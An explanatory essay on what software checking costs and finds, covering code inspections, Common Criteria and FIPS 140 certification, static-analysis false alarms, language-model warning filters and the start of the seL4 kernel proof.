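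The median effort was 22 person-hours per thousand lines, and the median yield was 12 defects. Of all the issues the teams recorded, 60 per cent concerned readability or coding style, 22 per cent led to no change, and 18 per cent were true defects.

The researchers considered estimating the detection rate from the overlap between reviewers, as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 defects and another finds 8, 4 of them the same. The second reviewer found 40 per cent of the first reviewer's defects, so 8 is perhaps 40 per cent of the total, which would be 20. At Lucent, reviewers often had no defects in common, either because they were looking for different things or because many defects remained, so the method gave no usable answer.

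The lack of overlap makes the result on team size puzzling, because four people who find different defects should find about twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams dismissed more issues in the meeting, perhaps including some real defects. The experiment may also have been too small to show a moderate benefit, because only 13 inspections used four reviewers and the results varied widely.

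In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues found that the code's size and function, together with the presence of two particular reviewers, explained about half of that variation. Team size, number of sessions and repairs between sessions explained about 2 per cent. They fitted the model to one project after the fact, but it suggests that a manager gains more from choosing good reviewers than from changing the procedure.

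### What meetings add

Fagan expected inspectors to find most errors in the meeting and treated preparation mainly as study. At Lucent, reviewers looked for defects while preparing, and meetings still produced 30 per cent of the defects. Lawrence Votta, one of the Lucent researchers, had earlier found that meetings produced only 5 per cent of the defects in 50 design inspections. Meetings also filter out false positives and trivial points, and at Lucent they dropped about a quarter of the issues reviewers brought.

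A better test compares how many defects people find by meeting and by spending the same time reading. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, describes such an experiment with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals. Some teams read a requirements document individually and then met, while others read it individually a second time instead of meeting. The teams that didn't meet found more defects but also reported more false positives. Only 5 of the 42 defects turned up more often in inspections with meetings, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. An industrial study of 3,000 inspections also found that those without meetings were as effective as those with them.

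Telling reviewers how to read made more difference. In another experiment described in the University of Maryland slides, reviewers who followed a set procedure for finding one class of defect did better than reviewers with a general checklist, and still found as many defects of other kinds. Reviewers with the checklist did no better than those with no instructions, which is a problem for Fagan's method because it uses checklists. Both experiments used requirements documents, so their results may not fully apply to code.

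### The Cisco study

SmartBear, which sells a code review tool, published a much larger study in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used the tool to review every change to a conferencing product before it went into the shared code, as later became common with pull requests. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that the reviews involved no meetings, printouts or stopwatches. The tool recorded the hours, lines and defects in about 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

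In CMCrossroads, SmartBear advised reviewers to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines or when they read quickly. SmartBear concluded that a reviewer reading more than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code.

SmartBear derived a one-hour limit on review sessions from two other limits, 400 lines per session and 400 lines an hour. The one-hour limit doesn't follow, because 400 lines an hour is a maximum speed, and someone reading a 400-line change at 200 lines an hour would need two hours. The company also appealed to a general belief that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes.

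In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley was wary of the study because it read like a sales pitch for the tool Cisco had used. His suspicion is reasonable, as SmartBear displays a Cisco manager's recommendation of the product alongside its description of the study. Conley was also concerned about the defect count. The developers had not logged defects reliably, so SmartBear's analysts read 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted a defect wherever a review had prompted a change, which meant that renaming a variable counted as much as preventing a crash.

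SmartBear's own article describes the 300 reviews differently, as a sample of those in which the author had annotated the code before the review. Such reviews made up about 15 per cent of the total and found very few defects. Authors could have caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or their notes could have made reviewers less critical. SmartBear chose the first, more flattering explanation after reading the sample, in which reviewers often argued with the notes. That is some evidence for it, but nobody tested whether the same authors did worse when they didn't annotate.

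The line count is also odd, at 64,000 lines per developer in ten months, which is far more than people normally write, and 1,280 lines per review, three times the recommended maximum. The total must include a lot of old, copied or generated code. Such code tends to arrive in large batches and contain few new mistakes, so it could account for part of the drop in defects in large changes.

### What an hour of reading finds

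The cost of finding a defect differs widely between these studies, mostly because they count different things. For Aetna, Fagan gives the speed of preparation and meetings. If four people took part, the two inspections together took about 24 person-hours per thousand lines. If the 46.5 days included all of that time, inspection took about 13 of them, and the ratio of checking to writing was 0.4, counting everything else as writing.

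| Record | What counts as a defect | Person-hours to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Aetna, 1975 | Any error in design or code | about 0.6 |
| JPL, 1987–90 | Major and minor defects, mostly in documents | 1.1 |
| The same | Major defects only | about 4.5 |
| Lucent, 1994–95 | True defects only | about 1.8 |
| The same | Anything that led to a change | about 0.4 |
| Cisco, 2006 | Anything that led to a change | under 0.1 |

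The figures leave out repair time, and those for Lucent are rough because they combine medians with averages. Counting defects as SmartBear did makes Lucent's inspections look four times as productive, but Cisco's 15 defects an hour is still about six times Lucent's rate. Some of the gap probably comes from dropping meetings and using fewer people, but differences in teams, code and record-keeping could also explain it.

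All of these records suggest that inspectors find fewer defects when they rush. JPL's teams found fewer defects per page when they covered more pages in one inspection, and the laboratory advised a limit of 40 pages for a two-hour meeting. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, in *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, blamed missing, incomplete or poorly prepared reviews for 66 per cent of the defects they analysed. Those defects took 73 per cent of the repair effort. Reviews are easy to blame in hindsight, though, because somebody could have caught any defect that escaped.

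The exact speed limit is much less certain, because none of these researchers assigned reading speeds at random. Reading speed can affect how many defects a reviewer finds, but finding defects also slows reading, because the reviewer stops to write them down. At Lucent, reviewers' preparation time was only weakly correlated (0.26) with the number of defects they found. The charts of defects per thousand lines also exaggerate the effect of size, because one defect counts as 50 per thousand lines in a 20-line change but 2.5 in a 400-line change.

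The choice of limit greatly changes the effort needed to check a big program. The University of Washington's lecture slide *Inspection rate* uses rates close to Fagan's and puts the inspection of a million lines at about 40 person-years. One person reading at 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, a little more than a person-year. The reading would take 625 working days if that person could concentrate for only four hours a day, as Fagan's schedule assumes.

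## Certification by outside evaluators, 1985 to 2026

Inspection records stay inside the company that made them, so a buyer has little reason to trust them. Governments buying software for classified work wanted an independent body to examine it, which led to certification schemes. Official figures exist for the cost of certification, but the schemes have kept few records of what evaluators find.

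### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted a standard known as the Orange Book, after its cover. It ranked operating systems from D, for those that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Most steps up required more protective features and more evidence that they worked. A C2 system had to log what each user did, and a B1 system had to label data by classification and enforce the labels. An A1 system needed no more features than a B3 system, but its vendor had to specify the design formally. Government evaluators assessed the systems without charging the vendors.

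European governments wrote their own criteria, so a vendor could face several evaluations of one product. In the late 1990s the North American and European agencies merged their standards into the Common Criteria. More than thirty countries now recognise its certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of failed evaluations written by an evaluator at an American laboratory.

*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the American scheme worked. The vendor wrote a security target, which listed the security functions it claimed for the product, the environment in which it assumed the product would run and the level of assurance it wanted. It then chose an accredited commercial laboratory and negotiated a price. The laboratory studied the vendor's design documents, tested the product and wrote a confidential report. Government reviewers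 at the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), then run by the National Security Agency, checked the laboratory's work and issued the certificate.

The certificate shows only that the product met the claims in its security target, so the buyer still has to work out whether those claims cover what they need. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products depend on each other, mentions a certified network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that its network interface was secure, which a buyer would not know from the certificate alone.

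Because the vendor pays the laboratory, a strict laboratory might lose customers. NIAP's reviewers and an annual accreditation check are meant to counter this. Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) reported that a NIAP official named Schaffer said in a 2004 talk that every product evaluated so far had been approved. That pass rate is weak evidence of how strict the laboratories were, because vendors can fix what the laboratory finds before the decision. GAO notes that they can also drop a faulty feature from the evaluation, which is harder to defend.

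### Seven levels of evidence

The Common Criteria separates a product's features from the evidence for them. It grades the evidence in seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. These were the main requirements at the time of GAO's report:

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | User guidance and a description of the product's functions, which the laboratory tests independently |
| EAL2 | An outline of the internal design and the vendor's own test results, some of which the laboratory repeats |
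| EAL3 | More thorough vendor tests, and controls on how the vendor develops and stores the code |
| EAL4 | A detailed design and part of the source code, with the laboratory's own search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL5 | All the source code, a partly formal design, and resistance to moderately capable attackers |
| EAL6 | A more detailed partly formal design, and resistance to highly capable attackers |
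| EAL7 | A formal specification and formal high-level design, with the laboratory repeating all the vendor's tests |

Under the Common Criteria, evaluators did not have to see source code below EAL4. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level a vendor is likely to be able to afford for an existing product. Even EAL7, the highest level, required formal methods only for the design, so a vendor could reach it without a machine-checked proof of the code.

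A product can also be certified at a high level for a modest security claim. Two of the vendors GAO visited had used a set of requirements called the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which covers only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. Microsoft had Windows 2000 certified against the same profile at EAL4 in 2002. The evaluators had examined the system in some depth, but the profile didn't require it to resist a determined attacker.

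A protection profile is a set of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and buyers can write their own. From about 2009 NIAP began replacing levels chosen by vendors with a requirement that products meet an approved profile, which has its own list of tests. In 2014 the member countries stopped recognising each other's certificates above EAL2, unless the product followed a profile they had written jointly. Profiles make firewalls easier to compare, but a vendor can no longer earn a higher American rating by submitting to a deeper examination. European schemes still use the high levels, especially for smart cards and chips.

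### Fees and the Green Hills estimate

In the 2004 talk, Schaffer put the cost of an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and the time at four to six months. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, give the same figures for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. GAO charted the costs and times that laboratories reported for EAL2 to EAL4 on scales that end at $350,000 and 25 months, so its sample did not include the most expensive evaluations. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) quotes a practitioner named Smith, who cited studies that put a typical evaluation at $250,000 and two years.

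These figures are about twenty years old, and they describe a system of levels that the United States has largely abandoned. GAO also found that vendors measure the duration from their decision to seek a certificate, while laboratories measure it from the signing of the contract. The fee excludes the work of writing the required documents, which laboratory staff told GAO took vendors about six months on average before testing could begin.

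The evaluation fee adds little to the cost of a large program. For a hypothetical product of 500,000 lines, an EAL4 evaluation would cost between 60 cents and $1.50 per line. Ganssle's *Getting it Right* puts the whole cost of most firmware at $20 to $40 per line, so the evaluation would add between 1.5 and 7.5 per cent. The fee would not cover a close reading of the code. At Ganssle's $200,000 per person-year, $750,000 buys less than four person-years, but inspecting 500,000 lines at the University of Washington's rate would take about twenty.

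The highest levels cost far more. Ganssle, citing a talk at an industry forum, wrote in 2009 that Green Hills Software had "apparently" spent about $1,000 per line to certify its operating system at EAL6+, meaning EAL6 with some extra requirements. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), by the developers of the seL4 kernel, also reports the figure and describes it as Green Hills' own estimate, covering everything from design to certification.

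The $1,000 figure is probably a forecast, because the link Ganssle gives suggests that the talk dates from 2004, and Green Hills got its certificate in 2008. The seL4 developers also had a reason to quote a high number, because they were comparing it with their own cost of under $400 per line. They say that a similar kernel with no assurance claims cost a half to a third as much as seL4, or roughly $130 to $200 per line. If Green Hills could have written an uncertified kernel for that price, checking cost it between 4 and 6.5 times as much as writing. But a university's costs may be a poor guide to a company's, and nobody seems to know precisely what certification at this level costs. Ganssle reports that the institute behind seL4 estimated $10,000 per line for EAL6, ten times the Green Hills figure.

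### What evaluators found

Schaffer said that evaluation had removed exploitable flaws from 30 per cent of products and added or extended security features in about 40 per cent. NIAP officials later told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, with an average of two or three fixes per product. One laboratory found faults in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

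At the fees above for levels 2 to 4, two or three fixes cost tens of thousands of dollars each or more, compared with an hour or two of staff time per defect in the inspection records. The comparison is a little unfair, since evaluators look only at security functions and buyers are paying for an independent opinion as well as fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited also said evaluation had improved how they developed software.

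Little data supports any of these numbers. GAO found that NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. The Defense Department admitted in its reply that most of NIAP's figures for 2004 and 2005 came from informal queries to laboratories. GAO recommended that NIAP start measuring its effectiveness, and the department agreed.

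### What they missed

In 2017 researchers from Masaryk University and their colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and it is safe only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's library saved time by choosing primes of a special form. This left so few possibilities that an attacker with only the public key could recover the private key, at an estimated cost of $20,000 to $40,000 for a common key length. The numbers were prime, so a test that checked only for that would have passed. Estonia had to update about 750,000 identity cards.

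Chips using the library had certificates at high levels. The damage also reached other certified products, because a card maker can build on a certified chip and cite its evaluation instead of repeating it. *Chain of trust* found that almost all references between certificates reflect a strong link of this kind, though the risk is less clear when the link is indirect, since the product may use little of the faulty part.

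EUCLEAK, published in 2024 by Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab, described another flaw in Infineon's code. The time needed for one step in making a digital signature depended on a secret number. Roche held a probe near the chip in a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, and worked out its secret key from the electromagnetic signal. An attacker would need to have the device, open it and use about €11,000 of equipment, so the danger to most users was small. But by Roche's count, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability testing.

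If each of those evaluations had had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about 1 in 4,600. The evaluations were evidently not independent. Laboratories use similar methods and accept each other's results, so they can all miss the same flaw.

Researchers choose chips that protect valuable things, and such chips often have certificates, so these cases don't show that certified products are worse than others. For a more systematic study, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, trained models to match Common Criteria certificates with entries in the US database of known vulnerabilities, and identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This correlation is among certified products only, and some of them attract far more people looking for flaws than others, so it cannot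 settle how much security a certificate adds.

### Cryptographic modules and the FIPS 140 queue

FIPS 140 is a narrower American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. Federal agencies that protect sensitive data with cryptography must use validated modules, and NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection. The standard has four levels, which differ mainly in resistance to physical tampering. A laboratory hired by the vendor checks that the module computes approved algorithms correctly, tests itself and protects its keys. NIST, which runs the validation programme with a Canadian agency, then reviews the laboratory's report.

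The review fee is modest. NIST's *Archived Notices* list $8,000 to $10,000 for a full submission from October 2018, plus $3,000 to $4,000 if the report needed extra work. Vendors pay the laboratory separately. For many vendors the wait matters more than the fee. The research project sec-certs tracks the public queue, and its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows at least 341 days in the queue between June 2025 and May 2026, 250 of them spent waiting for a review to start. Sec-certs also shows a Fortinet module in the queue for at least 348 days, 183 of them waiting. Neither total includes the earlier testing at the laboratory.

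The queue later shrank from 217 modules on 10 August 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). Of the 172 modules that NIST named in November, 69 were under review and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer NIST's comments. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, and 9 of those had joined that group since late October. So the long wait for a review to start had mostly gone, though some modules had been under review since the summer.

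Judging by its certificate numbers, NIST seems to have been working quickly before the deadline for the old version of the standard. The vendor EnQuanta received number 5312 on 5 June (EnQuanta, 2026). A Thales product had received number 5450 by around the end of July, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it issued about 17 a week between those dates.

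That deadline came from the move from FIPS 140-2, which dates from 2001, to FIPS 140-3. From April 2022 NIST refused 140-2 submissions that would have extended a certificate's life. Under its rules, the remaining 140-2 certificates moved to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. The modules kept working and were no less secure after the change, and NIST still supported buying and using them for existing systems. But Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, pointed out that NIST tells agencies not to include historical modules in new purchases, which could cause trouble for contractors in an audit. Allison's company sells Linux products to such customers, so it had an interest in their worrying about this.

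### Old versions and new fixes

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product. When a vendor fixes a vulnerability, the certified version still has the flaw, and the fixed version may have no certificate. A buyer who must use certified products then has to choose between following the rule and installing the fix.

GAO surveyed federal agencies. Of the 18 that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the list did not have the most current versions, and 7 said it lacked products they needed. Daniel Kent of Cisco said in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. Staff losses made the delays worse. NIAP had lost about ten reviewers in a year, while the number of products in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142. A new reviewer took one to two years to train. Later in 2006, NIAP said its funding had fallen significantly and it planned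 to charge fees.

Defenders of certification answer that vendors can avoid much of the delay. atsec (2006), a laboratory that sells evaluations, proposed running the evaluation alongside development so that the certificate arrives close to the product's release. One vendor GAO visited had already started evaluation before release. NIAP also let vendors submit only the changes in a new version, and NIST charges less, or nothing, to review some modified modules. These measures work best when changes are small and infrequent. Four submissions of BoringCrypto, Google's cryptographic module, were in NIST's queue in November 2026, so even a company with plenty of money for certification has to submit modules repeatedly.

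Not all critics thought the method was unsound. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, said that evaluation was "certainly no worse than any other inspection process" but objected that it was not cost-effective.

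## Static analysis and the cost of false alarms, 2000 to 2026

Inspection and certification are expensive because people have to read the code. In static analysis, a program reads it instead and can check millions of lines overnight. But people still have to read the warnings, many of which are wrong, and this triage is usually the main cost.

### How an analyser works

Some analysers look for code that breaks a rule. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe building and selling one such tool, Coverity, in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. One rule is that a program must release every lock it acquires. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The checker finds each call to `lock()`, follows the paths from it, and reports any path that never reaches `unlock()`. If no real run could take that path, the warning is a false positive.

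Other analysers work out the range of values each variable could have, which would expose the overflow in Bentley's binary search without a test on a billion-element list. Positions in a Java list run from 0 to at most 2,147,483,646, so the analyser gives `lo` and `hi` that range. Their sum could then reach 4,294,967,292, which is over Java's `int` limit of 2,147,483,647, so the analyser flags the line.

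A simple analyser that stores only a separate range for each variable would flag the corrected line too. It would calculate that half of `hi - lo` could be as large as 1,073,741,823, and that adding this to the largest possible `lo` goes over the limit again. In a real run the result always lies between `lo` and `hi`, because `lo` never exceeds `hi` inside the loop, but separate ranges can't record that relationship.

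Storing more facts about a program takes more time and memory, and because of the limit Turing proved, no general analyser can get every program right. Designers therefore choose which mistakes to accept. A sound analyser overestimates what the program might do, so it misses no defect of the kinds it covers but raises false alarms. Coverity's developers chose to skip code that was hard to analyse, sometimes whole files, and accepted that the tool would miss defects there. Avoiding only one kind of mistake is trivial because, as Dr. Dobb's points out, a tool can flag every line to miss nothing or flag none to avoid false alarms.

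### What a real finding costs

Suppose a tool produces W warnings, each takes time t to triage, and a share p of them are real. The triage takes W × t and turns up p × W real defects, so

cost of a real finding = t / p

The same formula applies to bug reports from people or AI systems. The share p depends on the code as well as the tool. If a share d of the places the tool checks contain a defect, and the tool flags a share r of those and a share f of the sound places, then

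p = d × r / (d × r + (1 − d) × f)

A hypothetical program has 10,000 array accesses that could go wrong. A static analysis tool flags 80 per cent of the faulty accesses and 5 per cent of the sound ones, and each warning takes ten minutes to check.

| | 100 real defects | 10 real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects flagged | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 14% | 1.6% |
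| Triage time | 96 hours | 85 hours |
| Time per real defect | 1.2 hours | 10.6 hours |

The tool wrongly flags only one sound place in twenty, but sound places so outnumber defects that most warnings are false in both programs. Triaging the warnings takes nearly as long for the cleaner program and gives a tenth of the benefit. For half of the warnings on that program to be real, the tool could flag only 8 of the 9,990 sound places.

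In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied warnings from an in-house analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent about code for its advertising business. Five developers and reviewers estimated that reading one warning takes about ten minutes. Of the 433 warnings in the final dataset, 105 were real, so reading each warning once takes about 41 minutes per real bug. Tencent has a second person read every warning that the first judges false, which raises the time to about 72 minutes.

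That dataset left out many false alarms that had incomplete records. With those included, over 90 per cent of warnings were false, and the time spent per real bug rises to more than three hours. Lucent's reviewers needed about 1.8 hours for each true defect, so the analyser did not clearly save time over reading the code, though it may have found defects that reviewers would miss.

### Why people stop reading warnings

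In Coverity's experience, trouble started when more than 30 per cent of warnings were false. By the formula, that rate adds only 43 per cent to the cost of a real finding, so wasted hours alone do not explain the trouble. Bessey and colleagues describe how people who have seen several false alarms lose trust in the tool and start to label any warning they don't understand as false, including real bugs, which lowers their trust further. The first few reports matter most. The company aimed for a false alarm rate under 20 per cent on its established checkers, and usually missed some real bugs as a result.

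Some of the warnings that customers called false positives were correct. One programmer wrongly insisted that a loop the tool had reported as dead code must run at least once. Coverity dropped some analyses because their warnings were hard to explain, and for years it did not report errors in how threads share data, although they were fairly easy to find.

Managers did not always want a tool to find more real bugs. At one company, version 2.4 of a static analysis tool found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200. After an upgrade to version 3.6, the tool reported 3,600 errors, and the manager was furious that his team's work seemed to have vanished. Many customers with more than a thousand old errors recorded them and fixed only new ones.

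Brittany Johnson and colleagues heard similar complaints when they interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All of them thought the tools were worth using, but false positives and the way the tools presented warnings discouraged their use. In *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software*, Kim and Kim (2025) give a small example from their own code. They followed the recommended practice for several SonarQube warnings, but the tool kept flagging the corrected lines. They counted 11 of 52 reports (21 per cent) as false, which is a little harsh because SonarQube presents these reports as code to review.

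Tencent requires its staff to read static analysis warnings before code can be merged, so they read them even though most are false. Google usually lets its engineers decide whether to read warnings, so its record is a better guide to what people will tolerate.

### Google's and Facebook's deployments

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a tool for Java. In 2006 a nightly run put warnings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In the second attempt, a small team sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During a company-wide week of repairs in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, about 16 per cent of those they reviewed. Many of the others were real bugs that were not worth fixing. The third attempt posted warnings as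 comments during code review, but engineers lost confidence in the tool because of false alarms, and each engineer could filter the warnings differently. Google ended this attempt in 2011.

Google then built simple checks into the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Before switching on a check, the team fixed every existing violation in the company's code. After that, a violation stopped the build, so nobody could ignore it. These checks had to produce no false positives.

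Less certain checks went into Tricorder, a system that shows warnings while a colleague reviews the change. Google limited "effective false positives", meaning warnings on which developers took no positive action, to 10 per cent. A correct warning that nobody understands therefore counts as false. For example, someone complained roughly once a week about a correct warning on a text-formatting function until the team reworded it.

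The team calculates the false-alarm rate from clicks on "Please fix" and "Not useful", and disables any analyser whose rate exceeds 10 per cent until its author improves it. By January 2018 reviewers were clicking "Please fix" over 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times, which suggests a rate of about 5 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because people who ignore a warning click neither button. The 10 per cent limit was a somewhat arbitrary choice, though other companies have settled on the same figure.

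At Facebook, the timing of reports from the static analyser Infer greatly affected whether developers fixed the issues. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the team first ran Infer overnight on the whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers. Developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that under 20 per cent of Infer's reports were false. When the team ran the same analysis on each change during code review, developers fixed over 70 per cent. Facebook has also reported a fix rate of around 80 per cent.

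Developers said that the overnight list made them drop their current task to think about unrelated code, and that it sometimes went to the wrong person. Showing a warning at review reduces t in the formula, because the author already has the code in mind. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the overnight list covered old code, while at review Infer normally reports only problems the change introduces. Old code has already been tested and used, so its remaining bugs tend to matter less. In a Google survey, developers judged 74 per cent of the problems shown at compile time to be real, compared with 21 per cent of those in code already checked in.

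The two companies also differed on how deeply to analyse. In 2018 Google's widely used checks were simple and mostly did not trace problems across functions. Facebook found that, for some kinds of bug, over half the fixes involved more than one function. Infer found one crash in the encryption library OpenSSL with a trace of 61 steps. For security, where a missed bug could expose users' data, Facebook tolerated more false alarms and had specialists sort them. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, found 43 per cent of the company's severe security bugs. Simple checks like Google's keep developers reading the warnings, but the bugs they can't find have to be caught some other way.

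### Astrée and Airbus

Some companies can't risk missing an error and are willing to pay for a tool that suits their code. Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues in Paris began building the analyser Astrée in 2001 for flight-control software. Astrée is sound, so if it raises no alarm, the program is free of the errors it covers, such as overflows, divisions by zero and out-of-bounds array accesses, provided that Astrée models the machine and the inputs correctly.

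The team's first analyser raised about 1,200 alarms on one such program. The researchers traced alarms back to the point where the analyser had lost a necessary fact, then changed it to keep facts of that kind. For instance, they made it track relations between pairs of variables and limits on the output of the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. By 2003 the count was down to 11. Later that year Astrée analysed the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in under two hours and raised no alarms.

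Turing's limit applies to methods that must work on any program, whereas Airbus's programs were unusually alike and simple. Software generated much of the code from engineers' diagrams, and the code ran in one main loop and never requested extra memory while running. Removing one false alarm therefore often removed many others. The work shifted from sorting alarms to improving the tool, which specialists did. Nobody seems to have published their hours, so the effort of checking can't be compared with the effort of writing. The result covers only run-time errors, so unlike a full proof, it doesn't show that the program sends the right commands to the aircraft's control surfaces.

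### Language models as filters

Most companies have neither Airbus's uniform code nor a team of specialists. Since about 2023, researchers have tried a cheaper method, using a language model to check each warning and filter out the false ones.

Du and colleagues tested this on the 433 Tencent warnings. With a basic prompt, four models removed only 26 to 52 per cent of the false alarms and dismissed 16 to 38 per cent of the real bugs. The best method first used static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program could reach the fault, then had a model judge whether those conditions could hold. It removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms for 12 cents or less per warning, but still dismissed 12 to 25 per cent of the real bugs. Overall accuracy does not show such losses, since one older, specially trained model scored 76 per cent by calling every warning false.

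With Claude Opus 4, the best method kept about 111 warnings, 83 per cent of them real, so finding a real bug would take 12 minutes of reading instead of 41. It also dismissed about 13 real bugs. The filter saves about 54 hours of first readings, or roughly four hours for each real bug it dismisses. Including Tencent's second readings, it saves about eight hours per dismissed bug. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's projects spent 5 to 17 hours fixing each defect they found in testing, so a filter like this could easily add more work than it saves.

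Du and colleagues also report that the models' explanations cut a reviewer's time from about ten minutes per warning to three. If so, reading all 433 warnings with explanations would take about 12 minutes per real bug, the same as using the filter, and no warning would be discarded unread. They did not test whether a plausible but wrong explanation would lead reviewers to dismiss real bugs.

Results also vary widely between collections of warnings. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four collections that they had labelled by hand, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of false alarms a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a warning false. A perfect model scores 1. The best scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the collection. Having models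 debate, or taking the most common of several answers, mostly didn't help.

Dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one, because a dismissal must hold for every possible run of the program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android sound driver. The driver rejects any 64-bit value above 16, then shortens the value to 32 bits and uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. An attacker can supply −4,294,967,279, which passes the check because it is negative but becomes 17 when shortened, so the loop writes past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug.

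Their own system, EVIDENT, leaves the decision to a sound analyser. The model writes a small program that sets up the code in question, and the analyser checks whether the error can occur there. The model could still hide a bug by assuming too much about the inputs, so EVIDENT makes it allow every value an input's type can hold. The researchers tested the system on 200 Android driver warnings, 40 of them real. With GPT-5.5, it removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the real bugs. Systems that let GPT-5.5 decide removed more false alarms but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the real bugs. EVIDENT left 98 warnings for people to read, or about two and a half per real bug instead of five. Its safeguards do not prove that a dismissed warning is false, and the researchers developed them on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model.

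*Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (2026) reports a more favourable result for filters. A logic solver first removed about 85 per cent of the warnings by showing that no run could take the reported path, and a model judged the rest. The researchers checked 50 warnings that the model had dismissed and found no real bugs, but a sample of that size can't exclude an error rate of up to about 6 per cent. With one of the two analysers, the model dismissed roughly 540 warnings, so it could have dismissed about 30 real leaks, compared with the 42 that the researchers confirmed.

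## Full proof of an operating-system kernel, 2004 to 2025

Astrée does not cover some errors, such as a wrong command to a control surface. Ruling these out takes a proof of functional correctness, which shows that the code never does anything its formal specification forbids. The proof of the seL4 kernel, by researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and UNSW Sydney, is the best-documented case.

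A kernel is the part of an operating system that has complete control of the hardware, so one bug in it can crash or expose everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which does little more than control access to memory, switch between running tasks (threads) and pass messages. Disk and screen drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program needs a capability, a token it cannot forge, to use any of the kernel's objects.

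The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Work began around 2004. On 29 July 2009 the team removed the last "sorry", the marker for an unproved step in the proof assistant Isabelle. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the project celebrates that date every year.

### From specification to machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes four layers. The top layer, the abstract specification, defines in logic what each request to the kernel does but not how. The original version, for example, specified only that the scheduler picks some thread that is ready to run, or none.

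The executable specification, the layer below, adds the algorithms and data structures, such as the scheduler's queue of threads for each priority level. The programmers first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, and ran it on simulated hardware to try out the design. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle to produce the specification.

The third layer is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. They could not ship the Haskell version because it depends on supporting software much bigger than the kernel. To prove anything about the C code, the team had to define exactly what a large part of the language means, including how bytes in memory represent numbers. The programmers also gave up a few C features, such as calling a function through a pointer. The fourth layer is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

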